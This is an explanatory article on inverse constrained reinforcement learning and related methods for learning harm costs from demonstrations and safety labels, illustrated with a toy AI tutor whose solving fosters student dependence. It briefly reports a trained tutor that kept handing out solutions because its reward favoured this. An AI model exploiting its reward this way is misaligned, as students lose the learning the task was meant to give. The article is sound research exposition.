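# Learning cost functions from sparse harm labels with inverse constrained reinforcement learning

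## The problem: a harm that nobody can write down as a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number for harm, the cost, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within a limit. A designer usually writes both as formulas. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is for cases where the designer can write a formula for the reward but not for the cost. The learner infers what is off limits from the behaviour of an expert who already avoids it. Related methods learn the cost from people who review the agent's behaviour and label some of it as harmful.

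Most of this work concerns robots and simulated cars, where harm is a sudden event such as a collision or a fall. Other harms develop over months. For example, a student who gets every answer from an AI tutor may gradually stop working independently, even though no single answer caused the harm. Nobody has a formula for this kind of harm, so it is a natural candidate for a learned cost, though that cost would be difficult to learn.

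### Reward, cost and budget

A *state* $s$ is the situation at one step, and an *action* $a$ is what the agent does there. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, often partly random, that picks an action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish gives an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards and costs less weight. A reward or cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, one that is ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now.

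If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. Add a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $b$, and it becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in the 1990s. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

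In words: among all policies whose total cost is at most $b$ on average, find the one with the highest average total reward.

A designer who subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward has to decide how large the penalty should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the profitable choice. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the point more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the announcement. Before training, a designer cannot check which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. Even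 a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent does not keep it safe during training. The paper also observes that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, marked by a budget, beyond which reducing the measured quantity further makes nobody meaningfully safer.

The size of the budget decides what kind of constraint it is. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the line at zero. With $b = 0$ and costs that are never negative, the policy can never take an action that carries any cost at all, and the constraint is *hard*. With $b > 0$ it is *soft*: costly steps are permissible as long as the average total stays under the budget. (Where some cost is unavoidable, the hard case is a budget equal to the smallest cost that any trajectory can have, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement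 Learning*, define it.)

A soft constraint limits cost only on average, so some episodes can far exceed the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. When Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation, one had an average cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The other policies they tested exceeded the budget even on average. If the episodes are people, a soft constraint can be satisfied while a small group bears all of the harm.

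### The budget as a price

Most algorithms for this problem do not handle the budget directly. They turn it into a price, by means of a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost. The training problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent maximises an ordinary reward of $r - \lambda c$, so $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Training alternates between adjusting $\lambda$ and improving the policy. Each round measures the current policy's average cost, raises $\lambda$ if that average exceeds $b$ or lowers it, though never below zero, if the average falls short, and then improves the policy under the new $\lambda$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that the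 multiplier grows while the policy violates its budget, so unsafe behaviour draws a heavier penalty. For example, a shortcut that gains 5 units of reward and carries 1 unit of cost has a net value of 2 at $\lambda = 3$, so the agent takes it. At $\lambda = 7$ the net value is −2, and the agent stops taking it. In OpenAI's car example, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate and training raises the penalty until the car meets it.

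A fixed weight on a harm cannot always replace a constraint, though. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent must spend a third of its time monitoring each of three places. If one place has a higher weight than the others, the best policy is to stay there forever. If the weights are equal, every policy earns the same reward, including those that break the requirement. No fixed set of weights therefore singles out the behaviour that the constraints require. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a 2020 argument by Csaba Szepesvári that constrained problems cannot in general be reduced to ordinary ones with a single reward. So a learner that recovers a weight for some harm has not necessarily recovered the rule behind it.

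### Why the cost may have to come from people

Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constrained learning therefore only moves the problem of specifying what people want from one formula to another. They reply that the techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They also conjecture, without testing it, that learned costs will carry over to new tasks better than learned rewards, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

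Driving involves harms that are hard to capture in a hand-written cost. Journey time is easy to score, but Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes are not. The formula would have to include every nearby car and pedestrian, and people disagree about what counts as aggressive. Even a quantity that is easy to measure may not separate harmful driving from harmless driving. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) consider the time a car spends outside its lane, which any simulator can record. Leaving the lane slowly to get round a pothole is fine, but leaving it at speed on a clear road is not. A person watching can usually tell the two apart without being able to state the threshold.

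A more modest remedy lets designers state how often an event may happen and leaves the trade-offs to the algorithm. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this in video-game environments and finds that tuning rewards by hand scales poorly as the desired behaviour gets more complicated. But the remedy only works if a program can detect the event. A program can detect a fall, but a person would have to judge whether a student has stopped trying.

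Language model training already uses a kind of learned cost. In Safe RLHF, a variant of training on human feedback, one model learns to score helpfulness and another learns to score harm, each from people's judgements of replies. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score under a threshold, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes. This is the same constrained problem as before, with one prompt and one reply in place of a trajectory. Judging one exchange at a time suits a request to build a weapon, but not harm that builds up across conversations.

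### Three kinds of evidence

If the cost has to come from people, it matters a great deal what they supply.

*Demonstrations by a careful expert* show what the expert gives up. In the cartoon that Anwar and colleagues use, the quickest way to a goal crosses a lower bridge with a lion on it, and the expert takes a longer way over an upper bridge. An observer who doesn't know about the lion, but knows that speed earns reward, can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge. The great advantage of this evidence is that nobody had to meet the lion to produce it. However, the inference depends on knowing the reward. Without that, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same route. The detour alone also does not show what the danger is or how bad it would be.

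*Flagged episodes* come from a judge who looks at a whole trajectory and accepts or rejects it. In these episodes the harm has happened, and the trajectories need not come from an expert. A flag shows that a violation occurred, but not at which step. Low and colleagues describe how extra checks can narrow this down. If a trajectory is still acceptable at step 20 but no longer acceptable at step 40, the violation occurred between steps 21 and 40.

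*Labels on single steps or outcomes* locate the harm much more precisely. A judge marks the moment of the collision, or a later test shows that a skill has been lost. These labels are rare because they are expensive. Chirra and colleagues compromise by cutting trajectories into segments. Shorter segments make the bad step easier to find but give the judge more segments to mark. Even a label on one exact step records where the harm became visible, which may be far from where it began.

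ICRL in the strict sense uses only demonstrations. Flags and labels belong to a separate line of work, learning from safety feedback, as do the paired comparisons that *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines with yes-or-no safety labels. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) makes much the same distinction, though the survey by Liu and colleagues includes one preference-based method among its ICRL algorithms. In practice, ICRL needs somebody who knows how to avoid the harm and does so consistently, whereas safety feedback needs only somebody who can recognise the harm after it has occurred, at least in a simulator.

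### Slow relational harm

*Slow relational harm* is damage to a person's trust, independence or relationships with other people that builds over many interactions, each harmless by itself. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm done by one bad output from harm that comes with gradual exposure, where a reviewer may find nothing to object to in any single output. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models this harm as a sequential decision problem. The user's relationship with the system moves through five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it displace other people. The system must infer the stage from what the user writes, and its replies change the odds of moving to a higher or lower stage. The stages are a modelling choice, and the planner built on them has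 been tested only on simulated users.

A cost function that confused heavy use with harm would penalise the wrong behaviour. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, such as relying on the AI as the main way to manage one's feelings, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, while observable relational harm appeared in 10.5%. Penalising every sign of reliance would therefore have mostly penalised conversations with no observable harm. But the 10.5% counts only harm visible in the transcripts, and many histories were probably too short to show harm that takes months to develop. In the wider pool of 130 donors, 63 had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered about a tenth of a day or less.

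### A tutor and a student over 20 sessions

Tutoring makes a good test case because people who train AI tutors already know that a tutor may give answers away instead of teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) gives the designer a weight that trades solved problems against good teaching, and expects a tutor with that weight at zero to give many answers away. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the incentive to do this by testing a simulated student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Without an explicit bar on handing over solutions, the tutor still did so in 61% of dialogues. Their full method includes that bar, but it trained out the good habit of gradually withdrawing support, because the benefit comes after the single dialogue on which the reward depends.

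So let an episode last longer than one dialogue. A tutoring assistant meets the same student for 20 sessions. In each session it has two possible actions: it *solves* the exercise, for a reward of 1, or it *coaches* the student through it, for a reward of 0.8. The student's dependence on the assistant is a whole number $x$, which starts at 0 and changes after every session:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + 1 & \text{if the assistant solves, or if } x_t \ge 3,\\ \max(x_t - 1,\, 0) & \text{if the assistant coaches and } x_t < 3. \end{cases}$$

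When dependence $x$ is below 3, coaching reverses the increase caused by solving. From 3 upwards, dependence is self-reinforcing and rises by 1 every session, whatever the assistant does. The harm becomes visible at $x = 8$, when the student can no longer manage the work alone. A teacher then flags the whole run of sessions, without identifying any particular one.

The numbers are invented and small enough to work through by hand. The reward does not include $x$, so in any one session solving looks better than coaching. A designer who knew the rule for $x$ could write the cost function in one line, but the designer here does not know it. At most, the designer has records of an experienced human tutor who coaches at the right moments, a set of episodes with and without the teacher's flag, and perhaps an occasional test that a student took without help.

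## Inferring constraints from an expert's behaviour

Every method that learns a constraint from demonstrations infers that when an expert passes up a choice with higher reward, something forbade that choice. For example, if a tutor coaches a student through an exercise when solving it for the student would have earned more reward, the method infers that solving it was forbidden.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an algorithm that makes this inference for robots. Given a demonstration, the algorithm samples other trajectories that would have done the same task better while satisfying the known constraints, such as how the robot moves and where it must start and stop. Since the expert used none of these trajectories, the algorithm labels them all unsafe. It then searches for a region that every unsafe trajectory enters and no demonstration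 touches. Usually many regions fit. For example, a wall anywhere along a shortcut would explain why the expert did not take it, and the method offers no principled way to choose between the possible walls.

### Which constraint best explains the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a ranking: prefer the constraint that makes the observed behaviour most probable. This requires a model of how probable each trajectory is. They took one from inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The model describes an agent that favours well-paid trajectories but does not always choose the best one. When every action has a predictable result, a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability

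$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')} .$$

The sum $Z$ runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent pursues reward. At $\beta=0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the trajectory with the highest reward.

A hard constraint $C$ removes some trajectories. Their probability drops to zero and the remaining trajectories share it out in proportion. Write $p_C$ for the probability that an unconstrained agent would have followed one of the removed trajectories. Each remaining trajectory becomes $1/(1-p_C)$ times as likely as before. So for $N$ independent demonstrations, none of which breaks $C$,

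$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid C)}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid \text{no constraint})}=\left(\frac{1}{1-p_C}\right)^{N}.$$

If $C$ forbids even one of the demonstrations, their likelihood is zero. Among constraints that seemed equally plausible beforehand, the best one therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out anything the expert did. When a high-reward behaviour is missing from the demonstrations, its absence is evidence of a ban, because banning it would remove a lot of probability. The absence of behaviour that hardly any agent would choose anyway is almost no evidence, because banning it would barely change the likelihood.

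Forbidding anything absent from the demonstrations makes them more likely, so a learner that maximises their likelihood and may forbid any combination of states and actions will forbid everything the expert did not happen to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action or feature, where a feature is a property that steps can share, such as a speed above a limit. For every candidate, the algorithm computes the share of unconstrained trajectories that would violate it at least once. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and recomputes the shares with the new constraint in force. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories by less than a set threshold.

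Finding the best combination of constraints is intractable in general, but two rounds of this greedy search are guaranteed to remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints could remove. The guaranteed share falls with further rounds but never below 63%.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm used 100 demonstrations to find a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Because the goal lay to the right, agents would rarely have made that move even without the ban, so the demonstrations looked the same either way. With a lower stopping threshold, the algorithm inferred more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were wrong.

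Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. They recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor and divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They first fitted a reward to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It left some blocked squares unmarked, but the squares it marked made these unlikely to be visited. It also marked three open squares that no walker in the recordings had happened to cross. This is a rare test with real people, but the experimenters could record the same task with and without the constraint, which is not possible in most applications.

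Because no demonstration may break the constraint, a single lapse by the expert rules out a true constraint, however often the expert otherwise respected it. Scobee and Sastry list this requirement as a limitation, along with the assumption that actions have predictable results.

### Three tutoring sessions by hand

We can check the formula on a three-session version of the tutoring example, with the student starting at $x=0$ and $\beta=5$. There are eight possible trajectories. Solving gives a reward of 1 and coaching gives 0.8, so each coached session lowers the total reward by 0.2 and multiplies the trajectory's probability by $e^{-5\times 0.2}$, or about 0.37.

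| Sessions solved | Number of trajectories | Total reward | Probability of each, no constraint | Probability of each, $x=3$ forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.391 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.144 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.019 | 0.032 |

The student reaches $x=3$, where dependence starts to reinforce itself, only after three solved sessions in a row. An unconstrained assistant would do this with probability 0.391. Forbidding $x=3$ therefore makes every other trajectory $1/(1-0.391)$, or 1.64, times as likely. Suppose an experienced tutor gives ten demonstrations and never solves three sessions in a row. Together, the demonstrations favour the constraint over no constraint by $1.64^{10}$, or about 142 to 1. An unconstrained tutor would avoid $x=3$ in all ten by chance about once in 142 attempts.

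The constraint is at 3, even though the harm only becomes visible at 8, because a tutor who wants to avoid 8 must stop before reaching 3. The next section discusses this further.

The figure of 142 depends heavily on $\beta$, which sets how hard we assume the expert was trying to earn the reward. With $\beta=1$, the same ten demonstrations favour the constraint by only about 6 to 1, because a tutor who cares that little about the reward would often coach even without the constraint.

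The result also depends on whether the tutor goes as far as the constraint allows. Forbidding $x=2$ would remove even more probability, 0.678, so the method selects that stricter rule unless some demonstration reaches 2. A tutor who follows the model and is bound only by the ban on 3 reaches 2 in about 47% of demonstrations. The chance that no demonstration reaches 2 is 15% with three demonstrations and under 0.2% with ten. But a tutor who is more cautious than necessary may never reach 2, in which case no number of demonstrations will correct the mistake.

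All of this requires $x$ to be in the record. If the record includes only whether the assistant solved or coached, the only candidate constraints are "never solve" and "never coach", and the demonstrations will almost certainly violate both. A later section covers dependence that the agent cannot see.

### A neural network in place of a list

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a list of states short enough to check one by one, and an exact model of how actions lead from one state to another. Neither is available for a simulated robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network and the exact model with samples from a simulator.

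Their network is a classifier, $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Its output lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 for a permitted step and close to 0 for a forbidden one. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, so one clearly forbidden step is enough to bring the total near zero. Anwar and colleagues put this score into the likelihood in place of the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory is allowed. The result has a simple gradient, which gives the direction in which to change $\theta$:

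$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{learner}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The learner is a policy trained to earn reward under the current constraint. The expert's term raises the scores of steps that the expert takes, and the learner's term, which comes from the normalising sum $Z$, lowers the scores of steps that the learner takes. The terms cancel where the two behave alike, leaving behaviour that earns enough reward for the learner to adopt it but that the expert avoids. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the gradient vanishes and the constraint stops changing.

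Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the learner's policy to maximise reward while its average cost, one minus the trajectory score, stays under a very small budget. A Lagrange multiplier does the balancing, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.
2. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Update the classifier several times with the gradient above, then go back and train the policy under the new constraint.

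In the cartoon with the lion, the learner first takes the lower bridge because it is quicker. The expert's trajectories never include that bridge, so its score falls, its cost rises, and the next policy takes the upper bridge.

Training a policy is by far the slowest part of the cycle, so the classifier gets several updates for each new policy. After the first update, the trajectories come from a policy trained under a slightly older constraint. Anwar and colleagues correct for this by weighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. If a step had a score of 0.8 when the policy was trained and now has 0.4, it counts half as much, since a policy trained under the new constraint would take it less often. The weights become unreliable when the old and new constraints differ too much, so the updates stop once an estimate of that difference passes a threshold. In tests on one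 of the robots, both the weights and the early stop were important.

The greedy algorithm kept constraints few by adding them singly. A neural network has no such brake. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever a score falls below 1, which makes every prohibition carry a price. The classifier should then forbid a step only if doing so explains the expert's behaviour well enough to be worth it. (The theory also calls for a term that keeps the learner's policy partly random, to match the assumed distribution of trajectories. In the experiments its weight was zero.)

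The method was tested on three tasks. In a small track world, agents earned 3 points for each move onto a marked tile, and an agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth over one tile instead of driving round the track. A single demonstration of 200 steps was enough to correct this. The other two tasks used simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and moving backwards was easier. The hidden constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, the learner matched the expert's reward and safety.

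A simpler baseline adapted from imitation learning, which adds a learned penalty directly to the reward, also matched the expert on the original task, but it did worse than ICRL in a transfer test. Anwar and colleagues imposed the constraints learned from the Ant on an Ant with two disabled legs, and on a Point robot whose task was to circle the origin at a distance of 10 units. For the Point robot, they first relearned the constraints from position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state has no counterpart there. Only the ICRL constraint let these new robots perform at expert level. Under the constraints from the imitation baseline and from a plain classifier, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, because both baselines had forbidden far too much. An agent that matches the expert on the original task may therefore have learned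 a badly wrong constraint, and the error only shows when the task changes.

Most of the evidence in this field comes from artificial experts, because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey and so nobody can score a constraint learned from them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and instead trains simulated experts on known constraints. In its standard setting, the benchmark discards any run that breaks a constraint. The paper also adds a method that learns a distribution over how permissible each step is, whereas the 2021 algorithm gives a single number. A single number cannot distinguish a step that the evidence shows to be doubtful from one with hardly any evidence.

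### Constraints that permit some cost

A careful tutor sometimes solves an exercise for the student. Suppose the real rule is to do this in no more than four sessions out of 20, on average. The demonstrations then contain many such sessions, none of them forbidden on its own, so a method that looks for forbidden steps can't recover the rule. Learning it requires a cost that adds up over an episode and a budget for the total.

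*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) introduced the first method for this case. The method fixes the budget $b$ in advance and learns only the cost function. This loses no generality, because doubling every cost and the budget together leaves the constraint unchanged. However, a learned cost of 3 shows how bad a step is only relative to the budget.

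The method keeps a growing collection of policies, $\Pi$, and alternates between two problems. Given the current cost function $c$, it finds the policy with the most reward whose average total cost is within $b$, and adds it to $\Pi$. It then looks for a new cost function,

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi} J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le b,$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the average total cost of policy $\pi$ under $c$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert. In words, it makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible while keeping the expert within budget. Each round prices out a policy that paid better than the expert's, until only behaviour equivalent to the expert's is left. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this happens if only one policy achieves the expert's reward.

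The working version gives up that guarantee. It replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies so far, which is much easier to optimise. It also gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, because otherwise the same behaviour would push the cost up when the learner does it and down when the expert does it. Reducing the weight of these trajectories brought only a minor improvement. The working version also uses a fixed penalty for going over budget instead of a Lagrange multiplier, which tended to cause oscillation.

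Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned cost with the true one in four small environments: two grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. The table gives the mean squared error over five runs; lower is better.

| Environment | Gaurav and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
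| Cart, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cart, middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Behaviour followed the same pattern. The distance between the learner's visits to states and the expert's was 1.63 for the new method on the first cart task and 12.32 for the 2021 algorithm. On Grid B, however, the imitation baseline did almost as well as the new method, at 1.29 against 1.26. The 2021 algorithm may have done poorly partly because it was run with the settings from the original paper. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that it needs separate tuning for each kind of constraint. That would be a practical weakness, since a user who does not know the constraint cannot tell when the tuning is right.

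They also applied the method to recordings of real motorway traffic, using each car's speed and its gap to the vehicle in front. The two older methods assigned a high cost to more of the speed and gap combinations that drivers had used than the new method did. The drivers' true constraint is unknown, so this only checks whether the learned costs are consistent with the recorded driving.

The method learns one constraint at a time and takes the reward as given. If the expert is not very good at earning reward, Gaurav and colleagues expect the method to infer constraints that don't exist but would make the expert's behaviour optimal. In the tutoring example, a tutor who coaches out of habit would look like one who coaches for the student's sake.

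### One rule behind many tasks

Demonstrations of a single task cover only a small part of the environment. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) propose learning one constraint from experts at several tasks, each with its own known reward. They give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up.

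They start with a single task and treat the problem as a game between two optimisers. One trains a policy to earn reward within the constraint. The other picks the constraint that most penalises this policy compared with the expert:

$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi).$$

Here $J_{r-\lambda c}$ is the average total reward after subtracting the cost weighted by $\lambda$, and the difference is the expert's lead over the learner on this measure. The constraint update widens that lead and the policy update narrows it. The learner may incur at most as much cost as the expert did, so no budget has to be set by hand.

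Unlike the earlier work, Kim and colleagues focus on the resulting policy, because they regard exact recovery of the constraint as unrealistic in most problems. They prove that at least one of the constraints found during training leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert, and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as training continues. This holds even if the expert is not optimal, but the true constraint must belong to the family that the learner searches.

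The guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations. Policies visit a wide range of states during training, so the constraint learner improves its objective by forbidding every state that the expert did not visit. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but it can make a new task impossible. Demonstrations from several tasks reduce this problem because the same constraint must permit every expert's behaviour, and each expert visits different states. A tutor who teaches algebra, essay writing and programming would supply this kind of evidence if the same rule about dependence applies to all three subjects.

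The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must reach the constraint's limit. Even a tutoring model with nine levels of dependence and two actions would require 18 experts. Far fewer tasks are needed to be safe on average over new tasks drawn from the same source. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it also grows with the square of the episode's length, so longer interactions require more tasks.

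In single-task tests, a simulated Ant had to keep below a speed limit or on one side of a line, and the learner received 20 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a version of the 2018 algorithm by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which they had to adapt because sampling whole trajectories is infeasible over more than 1,000 steps. For the line, their method recovered the constraint with an error of 0.000, against 0.311 for the older one. Its policy earned 72 more reward than the expert at a cost 134 lower, while the older method's policy earned 385 less at a cost 1,958 higher. For the speed limit, the errors were 0.006 for their method and 0.246 for the older one. Both policies earned slightly more reward than the expert but exceeded its cost, by 22 and 135 respectively. The learner was given that the constraint was a linear function of position or speed, which made it much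 easier to recover.

The multi-task test used a maze with walls that the robot could pass through at a cost. The learner had to infer where the walls were from ten tasks with different goals, without ever entering the true maze. From a single task, it wrongly inferred walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then averaging the ten, or taking the strictest, did not help. One network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the walls approximately, and its policies matched the experts after a single round.

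### Violations that exist only in a model

In the methods from 2021 to 2023, the learner has to break the constraint before the algorithm can forbid anything, because the learner's trajectories are the examples of what the expert avoided. This is harmless in a simulator, but with real students it would mean trying out the harmful tutoring first. ICSDICE, a 2024 method, learns from fixed records without new exploration, but those records must include past behaviour that may have broken the constraint.

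Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the violations artificially. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, first trains a neural network on the expert's safe records to predict how each action changes the state. It then makes 64 variants of a 24-step stretch of a demonstration by adding random noise to the expert's actions. The learned model predicts where each variant would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the final state's value. The method keeps only the variants with a higher predicted reward than the expert's actions and trains the constraint to reject them.

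If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, any variant that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint at some step, since otherwise the expert would have done it. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the variants against the true constraints on five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the variants that the method kept contained a violation.

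The other half of the method, and of its name, comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard description of the best point within a limit. Let $g(s,a)$ be a function that is positive where behaviour is forbidden and zero or negative elsewhere. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, an optimal expert satisfies

$$\nabla r(s,a)=\lambda\,\nabla g(s,a),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\, g(s,a)=0 .$$

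Where the limit does not bind, $\lambda$ is zero and no small change to the expert's behaviour would raise the reward. Where it does bind, going past the limit would raise the reward, and the direction of that increase shows which way the boundary faces. A demonstration therefore gives information about the constraint's shape where the limit binds. The method uses a simplified version of these conditions that treats each step separately, because the full version made training unstable.

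In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. On the five robots, Counterfactual KKT reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a speed-limited Ant, from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000-step episode to 2.8. The smallest, from 83.0 to 54.3, was for a HalfCheetah that had to stay out of a region behind it. Reward rose on two robots, but the extra safety reduced it somewhat on the other three.

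Neither half of the training worked well alone. When trained only on the synthetic violations, the constraint ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected every transition in the test data. When trained only on the optimality conditions, it was usually too permissive, and on four of the five robots its ranking of unfamiliar states was close to chance. The synthetic violations show in which direction from the expert's behaviour the unsafe states lie, and the expert's records keep the constraint from rejecting everything.

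The method needs no unsafe data to learn the constraint, but its evaluation used some. To match the test procedure for ICSDICE, Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies on a further 200,000 recorded steps of mixed behaviour, including violations, after filtering those records with the learned constraint. An application to people would need another way to obtain a policy.

The HalfCheetah checks are directly relevant to harms that build up. None of its variants broke the constraint at the first step, but by the 24th step 83% of them did, since actions change speed first and position only later. Looking ahead is therefore essential when the harm comes later than the act, and the prediction has to be right over the whole interval, which is difficult for a model fitted only to safe behaviour. In the tutoring example, an expert who never lets $x$ reach 3 leaves no record of what happens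 beyond it, so a model fitted to those records would wrongly predict that coaching still lowers dependence there.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

So far the learner has used whatever demonstrations it was given, but many of these contain little information about the constraints. For example, an expert who walks across the middle of an empty room shows that the middle is safe, but not where the walls are.

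*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, December 2025) lets the learner choose the situations in which the expert must act. The method uses the KKT conditions to find the points where a demonstration reaches the constraint boundary. It fits these points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the boundary and the uncertainty at every location. The method then draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the expert's shortest safe path should touch the true boundary there. It adds the new demonstration to the data and repeats the procedure.

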